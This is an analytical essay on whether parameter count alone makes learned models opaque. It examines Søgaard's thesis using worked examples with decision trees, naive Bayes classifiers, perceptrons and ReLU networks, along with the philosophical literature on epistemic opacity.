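# Is model size alone enough to make a learned model opaque to its users?

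## What it means for a model to be opaque, and what the question asks

A learned model is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A programmer chooses its general form, and a training algorithm fills in the details from examples. Spam filters are learned models, as are the systems that help doctors diagnose breast cancer and the language models behind chatbots. Such a model is opaque, in the everyday sense, when people can see its input and output but cannot tell why the one led to the other. Philosophers and computer scientists have blamed this on several features of modern models, including the number of their parts. Søgaard (2024) defended a strong version of that idea in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that size is enough to make a model opaque to the people who inspect it, and that no other common feature of neural networks is. Judging this thesis requires specifying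 what "opaque" means and which claim about size is being made.

### Parameters, trees and networks

A parameter is a number or split rule that a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. A model's size is its number of parameters. Conventional spam filters and models of customer risk had hundreds or thousands of parameters, by Søgaard's count, while large language models have tens or hundreds of billions.

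A decision tree is a set of nested if-else tests. One of Søgaard's examples tests an object's colour, then its shape, and outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. The tree has three split rules, one for colour and then one for shape on each of the two colour branches. Anyone who can read the tree can trace how it labels any object.

A naive Bayes classifier stores the probability of each class and of each feature value within that class. It multiplies these probabilities to score each class, and outputs the class with the higher score. Suppose classes 1 and 0 are equally common, and boxes make up 90 per cent of class 1 and 50 per cent of class 0, with cylinders making up the rest. A box scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for class 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for class 0, so the classifier outputs 1. A cylinder scores 0.05 for class 1 and 0.25 for class 0, so the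 classifier outputs 0. The method is called "naive" because it treats features as independent of one another within a class. A feature value therefore always favours the same class, whatever the other features are. This means no naive Bayes classifier over colour and shape can reproduce the tree above, where being red counts towards 1 for a cylinder and against it for a box.

Neural networks consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. With weights 2 and −1, a unit that receives 3 and 4 passes on 2; if it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. No single step is harder than school arithmetic. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. The units between input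 and output are called hidden units, and a deep network has several layers of them. Nobody has assigned these units a meaning. Training adjusts the weights on successive small batches of examples until the outputs are good enough, and what a hidden unit responds to is a by-product of that process.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The philosophical debate about opacity goes back to Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In the 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called many simulations "epistemically opaque" because nobody can directly inspect and check most of the steps from their first state to their last. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to X if X's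 nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Whether a model is opaque depends on both the person and the time. A step in a proof may be an important part of the justification for one reader and too trivial to mention for another. Humphreys held that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity of the path from model to application would disappear, though only human knowledge would have changed. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, separates the differences between individuals, who bring different knowledge and interests to a model, from the limits on how much information any human being can process. An argument that size makes a model opaque depends on these shared limits.

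The definition still has gaps. Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2023), in *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity*, object that Humphreys never explains what it is to know an algorithm. They define an algorithm as opaque to an agent who lacks a justification for its input, procedure or output. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that the word "elements" creates a dilemma. Dividing a simulation coarsely gives few elements, and a scientist can know their results. Dividing it into single additions gives far too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Counting parameters raises the same problem. A million parameters make a model opaque in Humphreys's sense only if a person needs to know more of them than a person can.

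On Beisbart's own account, which drops counting, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart adds "understand" because of a thought experiment about Susan, a super-scientist who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked them. She may still not grasp how one step depends on earlier ones, or be able to say what would have followed had a step gone differently. Beisbart illustrates this with a climate model, HadCM3, which predicted a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. Scientists can know the model's equations and starting conditions, and can have good evidence that the computer solved the equations correctly, but they cannot easily work out how the 0.44 metres would change under a different treatment of clouds without running a modified simulation.

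Beisbart also mentions Conway's game of life, in which a few simple rules determine how patterns on a grid change from step to step. Despite the simple rules, Beisbart regards simulations of the game as opaque, because it is very hard to understand how their outcomes arise. The game is not a learned model, so it is not a counterexample to a thesis about learned models, but it is a reason to look for counterexamples among small models that apply the same few parameters repeatedly.

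### Søgaard's two definitions

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity in learned models. A model is inference-opaque when human experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives output *y* for input *x*. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, how in general the training data produced its parameters. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Someone who finds a small decision tree on an old disk, with no trace of its training data, may be able to explain every output in the first way but none in the second. Both kinds of opacity concern the algorithm, and Søgaard leaves aside opacity that comes from the software or hardware. The thesis about size concerns inference-opacity, so "opaque" on its own will mean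 inference-opaque.

Unlike Humphreys's definition, this one specifies the agent and does not refer to a time. Several of its phrases can determine whether a model counts as opaque.

"Expert humans" could mean one competent person or, since the phrase is plural, a research group with a year to work on the problem. Beisbart's term "average scientists" is more specific. It refers to scientists who have built the setting, know the variables, the model and its implementation, and have just applied the method for the first time.

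The phrase "upon inspection" does not specify which tools a reader may use. A reader who may only look at the parameters can learn far less than one who may run the model on chosen inputs, switch off parts of it or use software to search for patterns in the weights. Beisbart considers a similar objection about simulations, that scientists can run further simulations until they understand the first one, and replies that this takes a lot of computing time and often yields only qualitative knowledge, so the first simulation was opaque to begin with. But Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean if the agent were a human and a machine together. Anyone who calls a large network transparent because researchers analyzed it with software has to answer that question.

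"In general" can be read in two ways, and the choice between them can decide whether a large model counts as opaque. A balanced decision tree twenty levels deep has 1,048,575 split rules, but any one input meets only twenty of them, which an expert can read in a few minutes. The tree is therefore transparent if "in general" means "for whatever input one picks". If the expert must instead have an account of the model's behaviour across all inputs, the tree is probably opaque, unless its million rules follow some pattern that a person can state briefly.

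Inference-opacity also involves a time limit, which the definition does not state. Søgaard writes that everything that happens inside a network is explicit and that one could in theory print it out. The network is inference-opaque because the computation is too complex for a human to grasp "in a reasonable amount of time". Søgaard credits the phrase to Beisbart, who used it about the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which involves more than a thousand configurations that no human could check by hand in such a time. Similar limits are common in this literature. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes Humphreys's notion as an inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner", and links this timing to the person who has to make the decision.

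When time is limited, size matters almost automatically, at least for a reader who must go through the parameters one by one. At one parameter a second for eight hours a day, a thousand parameters take about 17 minutes, a million take 35 days and a billion take 95 years without a day off. But Susan shows that someone can get through every step and still not understand, and a reader who spots a regularity in the numbers may understand them without going through them all.

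### Users and experts

Most people who are subject to a model's decisions are not experts and never see its parameters. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that an algorithm can be opaque to some users and not to others. They cite Burrell's (2016) three sources of opacity: scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. Only the first concerns size. COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is a black box to anyone without proprietary access, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow.

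Søgaard's definition of opacity assumes that the people are competent and have the model in front of them. If "opaque" meant opaque to ordinary users instead, many small models would qualify. The three-rule tree for coloured shapes would be opaque if its owner kept it secret, or if the user could not read an if-else statement. A model that is opaque to experts will usually be opaque to ordinary users too, as Beisbart says of laypeople and simulations. But a model that is transparent in Søgaard's sense may still be opaque to an ordinary user, such as a person whose loan application was rejected because of its output.

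### Three claims about size

Søgaard added five common properties of neural networks, one at a time, to small, transparent models and concluded that only size produces inference-opacity. The other four were continuity (computing with continuous values), nonlinearity, instrumentality (reliance on internal variables that training creates without a given meaning) and incrementality (training on small batches in sequence, so the result can depend on their order). This conclusion and some remarks near the end of the paper contain or suggest three different claims.

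| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency claim | Every model that is large enough is inference-opaque | One large transparent model |
| Only-source claim | No property other than size is enough by itself to make a model inference-opaque | Another property that makes every model with it opaque, small ones included |
| Small-model hypothesis | No small model is inference-opaque | One small opaque model |

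The sufficiency claim needs a threshold, since otherwise a defender could dismiss any transparent model as not large enough. Søgaard gives no figure, but says that most people could not follow a tree with thousands of nested if-else statements, and that cutting a network from a million parameters to 50,000 is "clearly insufficient" to make it transparent. One transparent model with a million parameters would therefore count against the claim as Søgaard holds it. "Small" also lacks a clear threshold. A network with two parameters is small by anyone's standard, but between that and a few thousand, two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is small enough to be a counterexample.

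The only-source claim, that size is the only sufficient source of opacity, goes further than the comparison of five properties. In the abstract, Søgaard states that each kind of opacity "stems from only one of these five properties", which leaves open whether some sixth property could also produce it. Søgaard concedes in the body of the paper that there is no proof of the only-source claim, and that a proof would have to examine every possible source. A single small opaque model would not automatically refute the claim either, because two or three properties might together make a model opaque even if none would alone.

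Søgaard offers the small-model hypothesis as a "bold empirical hypothesis" because Søgaard found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, however instrumental the model or incremental its training. In the next sentence, Søgaard writes that the discussion gives strong evidence that size is sufficient for opacity. The failed search cannot be part of that evidence, because the sufficiency claim is only about large models. It is compatible with small models being either transparent or opaque, so even examining every small model ever built would not show whether it is true. In the same way, a trial in which nobody falls ill on a low dose of a drug cannot show that a high dose makes people ill. Testing the sufficiency claim requires examining models with a great many parameters to find out whether experts can explain their outputs.

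## Adding one property at a time to a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier

Writers have blamed the opacity of neural networks on size, continuity, nonlinearity, instrumentality and incrementality. Large networks usually have most or all of these properties, so inspecting such a network cannot show which property makes it opaque. Søgaard starts from a small model that people agree is transparent, adds one property "in the most natural way" and asks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, Søgaard counts the property as a sufficient source of opacity.

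Adding a property to a small model is a better test than removing one from an opaque network. The network may have several sources of opacity, so it could stay opaque after one is removed.

The starting models are the tree for coloured shapes and the naive Bayes classifier from the previous section. An expert can explain why a red cylinder gets a 1 by pointing to just two of the tree's rules, that the object is red and that red cylinders get a 1. Søgaard's article misprints one of the classifier's probabilities. It gives cylinders a share of 0.1 in class 0, but the correct figure is 0.5, because boxes have 0.5 and the two must add up to 1. With the printed figure, a cylinder would score 0.05 for both classes, so the scores would not favour either class. The scores in the previous section already use 0.5. They give a box a 64 per cent probability of being in class 1 (0.45 out of 0.45 + 0.25)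 and a cylinder 17 per cent (0.05 out of 0.05 + 0.25).

### Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality

Continuity does not seem to make a model opaque, though people may find yes-or-no rules easier to reason with than decimals. The naive Bayes classifier computes with continuous values, and an expert can still explain its outputs by pointing out that boxes are more common in class 1 and cylinders in class 0. Someone might object that probabilities are an exception because people meet them in everyday life. Søgaard's best reply is a small tree that tests whether a person is above a certain height and older than 15. The tree is easy to follow, even though height and age are continuous and are not probabilities. If continuity is not a source of opacity, converting a large network's weights to binary values will not make it transparent.

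A linear classifier adds up a fixed contribution from each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes does this on a logarithmic scale, where being a box contributes ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 towards class 1 and being a cylinder contributes ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61. The tree for coloured shapes is nonlinear because the effect of colour depends on shape. It is still transparent, so nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque.

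Søgaard also makes naive Bayes nonlinear by adding a rule that outputs "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The shape classifier then outputs "confident" for a cylinder (17 per cent) and "not confident" for a box (64 per cent). The nonlinearity matters more in a classifier of product reviews, where the same kind of rule can pick out opinionated reviews. It puts very positive and very negative reviews in one class and lukewarm ones in the other, which no single cut-off could do, but the rule is still easy to understand.

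Neural networks get their nonlinearity from functions such as ReLU, which resemble a simple tax system with a threshold. Søgaard chains two functions of this general kind:

- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is greater than 30, and x otherwise;
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is greater than 15, and x otherwise.

| Input x | f(x) | Output g(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | x | x | 10 gives 10 |
| More than 15, up to 30 | x | 4x + 3 | 20 gives 83 |
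| More than 30 | 3x + 4 | 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19 | 40 gives 499 |

An expert can replace the chain with these three cases, which are as easy to read as a tree with two splits.

Søgaard also notes that deep networks often learn nearly linear functions and still seem opaque. This is evidence that a model can be opaque without much nonlinearity. It doesn't help answer the question here, whether nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque, so the argument depends on the small examples.

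Søgaard tests instrumentality, the reliance on internal variables without a given meaning, by comparing a hidden unit to mass in physics. Mass is the product of volume and density, so anyone who computes momentum as mass times velocity is using mass as shorthand for that product. A decision tree with a rule about mass would be no harder to understand than one with rules about colour. But the comparison makes networks seem easier to understand than they are, because mass has a name and a role in physics that people already know, and a hidden unit has neither.

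For a fairer test, suppose a tree uses a variable that has no name, and outputs 1 whenever twice its first input minus its second is greater than zero. An expert can still say that the output is 1 because the first input is more than half the second. Søgaard makes a similar point with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into k groups around central points. Researchers traditionally class k-means as transparent, even though its groups need not match any category that people use. Instrumentality is therefore not sufficient for inference-opacity either.

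### Why incrementality affects only training

Søgaard argues that incrementality cannot be sufficient for inference-opacity, because a model's past does not affect how hard its present state is to explain. Suppose a network reaches certain weights after training on thousands of examples. There is a tiny but nonzero chance that another network starts with exactly the same weights before seeing any data. Since the two networks are identical, they must be equally opaque. This argument does not establish whether incremental training tends to produce weights that are harder to understand than those another method would find.

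A naive Bayes classifier is not training-opaque either, because it is easy to explain how the data produced its parameters. If nine out of ten examples in class 1 are boxes, the classifier stores 0.9, and shuffling the examples makes no difference. This is still true with a million parameters, because an expert can recompute any one of them by counting. Søgaard concludes that size alone does not make a model training-opaque.

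The weights of a perceptron, a network without hidden units, can depend on the order of its training examples. For example, a perceptron might label product reviews using two weights, one for the word "great" and one for the word "cheap", that both start at zero. It labels a review positive if the weights of the words in it add up to more than zero. Whenever it mislabels a positive review, it adds 1 to the weight of each word in that review. It trains on two positive reviews, one containing only "great" and the other containing both words.

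If the "great" review comes first, the perceptron mislabels it and raises the weight of "great" to 1. It then labels the other review correctly, so training ends with a weight of 1 for "great" and 0 for "cheap". If the review with both words comes first, both weights rise to 1 and the "great" review causes no further change. Both perceptrons label the training reviews correctly, but the first labels a new review that contains only "cheap" negative, while the second labels it positive.

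Anyone can explain the outputs of either perceptron, so sensitivity to order has not made them inference-opaque. It has barely made them training-opaque, since an expert who knows the two reviews can tell from the weights which came first. Søgaard's example is a network with two parameters whose training data may include millions of examples, in a random order that nobody stored. Even ten examples can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The network's opacity comes from sensitivity to order combined with a long, unrecorded training sequence.

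Order effects also occur in practice. *f-INE* (2025) describes training a small network on images of handwritten digits, then training it again after swapping just two examples. The paper reports that three standard methods of estimating each training example's influence on a model give inconsistent results when the order of the data changes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adopts Søgaard's two definitions and considers what order effects could mean in medicine. Two hospitals might update their copies of a diagnostic system on the same data in a different order, and then get different diagnoses for patients with the same symptoms.

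A network's random starting weights can also cause such differences. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the starting weights and the order of the data had about equally large effects on how networks handled inputs unlike their training data. Søgaard acknowledges a similar effect in a footnote on k-means. The algorithm usually starts from random central points, and its final groups generally depend on them, so it is training-opaque even when it processes all the data at once. Random initialization is not among the five properties, so testing only those five can miss a source of training-opacity.

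How opaque training is also depends on what an explanation "in general" has to cover. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the dataset affects the range of outputs across many training runs, instead of explaining a single run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which subject areas in the data contributed most at different stages of training. In language models with 160 million parameters, the broad pattern stayed the same when the data order and starting weights changed, although a failed run of a larger model showed a different pattern. Researchers may therefore be able to say in general which kinds of data mattered at each stage, even if nobody can say why a particular weight has its value.

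### Incremental training without order effects

Some algorithms learn from one example at a time and still reach the same result whatever order the examples come in. Søgaard's example is ID5R, which Utgoff introduced in *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (1989). It builds the same tree as ID3, an algorithm that uses all the training data at once. ID3 calculates how much uncertainty about the class would remain after a test on each attribute, puts the test that leaves the least uncertainty at the top of the tree, and repeats this on each branch.

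Utgoff illustrates ID5R with eight people described by height, hair colour and eye colour, three of whom belong to the positive class. After three people, the tree tests eye colour first. The fifth person makes hair colour the better first test, so ID5R rearranges the tree. Among all eight people, those with dark hair are negative, the one with red hair is positive, and those with blond hair are positive if their eyes are blue and negative if their eyes are brown. Testing hair colour leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the class, compared with 0.61 for eye colour and 0.95 for height, so ID3 would also test hair colour first.

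ID5R can rearrange the tree correctly because it stores the training examples in the tree. An earlier algorithm, ID4, keeps only counts and discards whole branches when a different attribute becomes the best test. Utgoff shows that if ID4 repeatedly sees the eight possible combinations of three switches in a fixed order, it may never settle on a tree for a rule as simple as whether an odd number of them are on. ID5, ID5R's immediate predecessor, rearranges the tree but does not recheck every branch, so its final tree may differ from ID3's.

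Cornuéjols (1993) explains this more generally in *Getting Order Independence in Incremental Learning*. An incremental algorithm's result does not depend on the order of its training examples if the algorithm finds the best available hypothesis at every step and keeps all the information it might need to revise its choice. These sufficient conditions are demanding, and Cornuéjols found that the necessary conditions are just as hard to meet in practice. The usual way of training a neural network meets neither sufficient condition, because it adjusts the current weights slightly after each batch and keeps no record of the alternatives.

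Even ID5R builds the same tree as ID3 only if both break ties between equally good attributes in the same way. The tree for coloured shapes contains such a tie. If the four kinds of object are equally common, neither colour nor shape alone helps predict the class, so a tree that tested shape first would be just as good. To explain why this tree tests colour first, an expert needs to know the tie-breaking rule as well as the data.

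### Opacity with a complete record of training

Søgaard compares asking how a network arrived at its parameters to asking how someone became the person they are, which would take a complete record of that person's life. But a developer can record a network's training, and Søgaard accepts that how the network reached its final state is then accessible. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) goes further and describes the training procedure as transparent even though the trained model is opaque. Students in a first machine-learning course often write the procedure themselves. The paper's claim doesn't quite contradict Søgaard's, because a person can know the rule for changing weights without knowing how it led from a given dataset to a given weight.

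Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even a researcher with the rule, the data, the settings and the code may not understand how a network learns. They call this "learning opacity". It is wider than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data led to the parameters, because it also covers broad features of training, such as how quickly a network improves.

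They attribute learning opacity to sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to the training data and their order, and feedback. Feedback arises because the training algorithm calculates how the error would change if a weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the step depends on the current values of the other weights, which are changing too. They illustrate sensitivity to a starting value with the logistic map, an equation from population biology that turns a number x into 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.530, while a start of 0.52 leads to 0.996.

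For neural networks, Stein and Raidl rely on earlier experiments. In one, whether the network learned depended on a single setting of the distribution from which researchers drew its starting weights. In another, an invisible change to one training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers often cannot foresee even the broad effects of a choice before training and have to use trial and error. They acknowledge that it is debatable whether a change in the distribution of starting weights counts as small.

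Stein and Raidl's dispute with Søgaard over access is partly about what people want to understand. A complete log of training would show how each weight reached its value, but no one could tell from it what would have happened if the training examples had come in a different order or the weights had started at different values. Beisbart's super-scientist Susan is in the same position after checking every step of a simulation. The experiments support Stein and Raidl on this point, but they do not show that feedback or sensitivity is enough to make learning opaque. The perceptron for reviews has both. Whether the second review changes the weights depends on how the first changed them, and swapping the reviews changes the result. An expert can still explain its training completely and predict the effect of a swap.

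### What the test can and cannot establish

Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties form a grid.

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Trees and naive Bayes classifiers with millions of parameters |
| Continuity | No | No | Small naive Bayes classifier |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Tree for coloured shapes |
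| Instrumentality | No | No | Small models with compound or hidden variables |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result in any order | Perceptron, with ID5R as the exception |

The negative verdicts on inference-opacity are well supported. If nonlinearity were sufficient, every nonlinear model would be opaque, so one transparent nonlinear model refutes the idea. The model is a counterexample even if it is tiny, was chosen for its simplicity, or had the property from the start, as naive Bayes had continuity.

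The positive verdicts are weaker. Søgaard writes that if adding a property turns a model opaque, that property is a sufficient condition for opacity. This does not follow, because the property may make that model opaque only in combination with something else about it. Striking a dry match can light it, but striking is not sufficient, because a wet match stays unlit. Søgaard accepts a reviewer's description of the test as an application of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all respects but one. Such a comparison can show that a property made the difference in one setting, but not that it would do so in every setting.

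ID5 and ID5R both add incrementality to decision trees, but only ID5 makes them training-opaque by Søgaard's standard. Søgaard therefore limits the verdict on incrementality to algorithms that aren't guaranteed to reach the same result. The verdict on size has no such limit, but it could also be too broad, because some large models might have a feature that keeps them transparent, just as ID5R's stored examples keep its training transparent. Finding that a few large trees or naive Bayes classifiers are opaque would not rule this out.

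### When a hard case counts as a large one

Readers may accept all of the small examples and still doubt that they show much about neural networks, because understanding one ReLU does not mean understanding a long sequence of them. Søgaard replies that only a sufficiently long sequence would be opaque, which is "a recourse, again, to model size". Søgaard answers the parallel objection about hidden variables similarly, arguing that a variable becomes hard to understand when it combines many inputs in a complex way, which is also a matter of size.

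The reply works when a model gets harder to understand only because it has more parameters. But it equates the length of a sequence, the number of inputs and the number of parameters, which can vary separately. The logistic map uses one fixed parameter, 4, however many rounds it runs, but more rounds make the calculation longer and the result harder to predict. A learned model that applies the same weights repeatedly could behave similarly.

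Models with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in complexity. Unlike f and g above, a true ReLU does not jump at its threshold. If each layer of a network contains only one ReLU, the graph of its output against a single input has at most one sloping stretch, with a flat stretch on either side. Adding layers doesn't change this, because each new layer can only flatten more of the slope. With two ReLUs in each layer, a network can fold its input range in half at every layer, doubling the number of straight pieces each time. After ten layers, the graph is a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, although the network has only 61 weights and constants. A thirty-layer network with one ReLU per layer has about as many parameters but never produces more than three pieces.

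An expert can explain the zigzag network as ten folds in a row because its layers all do the same thing, so it is not a small opaque model. If training had given each layer different weights, the network would still have 61 parameters, but there might be no such short description, and an expert might have to work through the pieces one by one. Anyone who called this irregular network opaque because of its size would have to mean the number of pieces in its output or the length of its shortest explanation, not the number of parameters.

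Søgaard partly anticipates this in a footnote, writing that parameters can play more or less complex roles and that some architectures need a million parameters to express what others express with a thousand, but still maintains that opacity results from size. But if a thousand parameters in one arrangement are as hard to understand as a million in another, then the arrangement matters too, even if it never makes a model opaque by itself.

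The reply also risks making the small-model hypothesis impossible to refute. If every model that is hard to understand counts as large, no small model can be opaque. To avoid this, researchers have to use the number of parameters to decide whether a model is small before they ask whether experts can explain it.

Applied consistently, the reply would also change the verdict on training. A perceptron that learns from two reviews is easy to explain and becomes hard to explain only when it learns from a great many. By Søgaard's reasoning about long sequences of ReLUs, training-opacity would then come from the number of training steps, and incrementality would not be sufficient for it. Søgaard's own estimate of what it would take to summarize a network's training also grows with the number of batches. For *n* parameters and *m* batches of data, it is at least *m* × *n*² interactions, so a network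 with two parameters that trained on a million batches would need four million. Søgaard could avoid this conclusion by counting a property as sufficient even if it produces opacity only on a large scale, but could then no longer dismiss nonlinearity and instrumentality just because models that have them are transparent when small.

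## A naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters

To argue that size alone is enough to make a model opaque, Søgaard imagines a very large decision tree or naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes is the harder test of this claim, because each feature contributes to its output separately. Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to say that such a model would stay transparent even with a million parameters, since an expert could go through them one at a time and pick out the ones that matter. Søgaard replies that there can be too many important parameters for a person to keep in mind.

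### How the classifier adds up evidence

For features x₁ to xₙ, a naive Bayes classifier's score for class 1 against class 0 is

ln(P(1)/P(0)) + ln(P(x₁|1)/P(x₁|0)) + … + ln(P(xₙ|1)/P(xₙ|0)),

where P(1) is how common class 1 is, and P(x₁|1) is how common the first feature's value is within class 1. The classifier outputs 1 if the score is above zero.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that guesses whether a radio listener is younger or older from the stations they like. In the example, one listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4.

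| Evidence | Probability for younger listeners | Probability for older listeners | Contribution to "younger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listeners | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.20 |
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 |
| Dislikes station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 |
| Dislikes station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.16 |

The contributions add up to 2.53, so the classifier outputs "younger". Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 is enough to guarantee this output, because the score is still just above zero, at 0.05, when the other two answers are as unfavourable as possible. These two answers are a sufficient reason for the output, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees it whatever the other features are.

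To find a shortest sufficient reason, Marques-Silva and colleagues calculate how far the score would fall if each feature took its least favourable value. It would fall by 6.42 for station 1, 5.89 for station 2 and 2.49 for station 4. It would not fall at all for station 3, because liking that station already counts against "younger". They then keep features, starting with the one with the largest fall, until the rest can no longer reverse the output. They prove that this always gives a shortest sufficient reason, and a computer can do it quickly even with very many features.

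### The argument from memory limits

Søgaard cites this result and accepts that a computer can quickly find a short explanation when one exists. But many outputs have no short sufficient reason. A positive film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight positive and four negative. An expert can still say that these eight words outweigh those four. But as reviews get longer, the words that decide the outcome eventually become too many to hold in short-term memory. Søgaard concludes that a naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters is opaque.

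Psychologists' estimates of this limit are low. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven*, put it at about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later put it at about four "chunks", or meaningful groups of items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates chunks with 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits in four groups. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* explains that Cowan's estimate applies when people get little help from grouping or long-term memory. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were also kept from silently rehearsing a list of words recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair.

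If these limits determined which models are opaque, very small models would be opaque too. The 100-word review has twelve relevant words, more than either Miller's or Cowan's estimate allows. A naive Bayes classifier with only those twelve words in its vocabulary would have 25 parameters, two for each word and one for how common the classes are. If this classifier is opaque and 25 parameters count as small, Søgaard's small-model hypothesis is false.

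The example also makes the review longer rather than the model larger. A classifier with a twelve-word vocabulary may have to add up hundreds of contributions if a long review keeps repeating those words, while one with a million parameters may have to add up only six if it ignores absent words and the review contains six words from its vocabulary.

An expert also does not have to hold every contribution in mind at once. They can add the contributions one by one, like a long column of figures on paper, keeping track of only the running total and the next figure. Adding a million contributions this way would take too long, but the expert would not have to remember more at any step.

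People can also hold more in short-term memory when they can group the items. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits, such as 101 as 5, until he could repeat about 40 binary digits after one hearing, compared with about nine for most people. How much of a model an expert can hold in mind therefore depends partly on whether its parameters form patterns.

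### A majority vote among 1,001 features

Suppose a naive Bayes classifier has 1,001 yes/no features and two equally common classes. Each feature is "yes" for 60 per cent of class 1 and 40 per cent of class 0. Each yes adds ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to the score, and each no subtracts the same amount. The classifier therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least 501 features are "yes".

When all 1,001 features are "yes", the shortest sufficient reason has 501 features. Holding only 500 fixed would not be enough, because the other 501 could all change to "no" and reverse the output. Any 501 features would do, and the number of ways to choose them has 300 digits, so presenting one of these lists as the explanation would be arbitrary. Real classifiers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In tests on 37 datasets, Marques-Silva and colleagues found an average of more than 29,000 sufficient reasons per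 input. They counted only reasons from which no feature could be dropped, and stopped at a million.

Accepting a little uncertainty shortens the list. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes the size of explanations as one of the most visible limitations of this approach, and studies sets of features that make an output probable instead of certain. Fixing 51 features at "yes" makes the output 1 with a probability of about 95 per cent, if each remaining feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". That is a tenth as many features as certainty requires, but still far more than anyone can hold in short-term memory.

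Yet the whole rule fits in one sentence: the output is 1 if most of the features are "yes". An expert who knows this rule can explain any output and say how many features would have to change to reverse it.

The same sentence describes a classifier with 500,001 such features, which has 1,000,003 parameters and a shortest sufficient reason of 250,001 features when every answer is "yes". This large model is transparent, so it refutes the sufficiency claim if size means the number of parameters. The argument from memory limits fails here because it assumes that an explanation has to list the deciding features. Even Søgaard's film reviews don't need such a list if all the words have equal weight, because "twice as many positive words as negative ones" explains the output for 50, 100 or 5,000 words.

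A sceptic could object that the expert has to discover the pattern before stating it. An expert can easily see that the first few pages of parameters repeat 0.6 and 0.4, but would need weeks to check by eye that none of the million differs. A computer could check this in a moment, so the example depends on letting experts use at least simple software when they inspect a model.

Real data would also be unlikely to give every feature exactly the same weight. If the weights varied by up to 10 per cent either way, the majority rule would still always give the right output when more than 55 per cent or fewer than 45 per cent of the features were "yes". In closer cases, the expert would have to look at the weights. In a real classifier of film reviews, "masterpiece" may count many times as much as "pleasant", and there may be no short rule that covers the whole vocabulary. The majority example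 shows that a million parameters need not make a model opaque, but not that a typical model of that size is transparent.

The classifiers with equal and irregular weights have the same form, and only their parameter values determine whether one sentence can describe them. This also counts against the claim in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form and not on the specific values of its parameters.

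### Reading one weight at a time

Even when the weights are irregular, an expert can read each one separately. If adding "dull" to a review lowers its score by 1.2, it does so whatever the other words are. To find out whether a review would be classified as positive without that word, the expert adds 1.2 to its score. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

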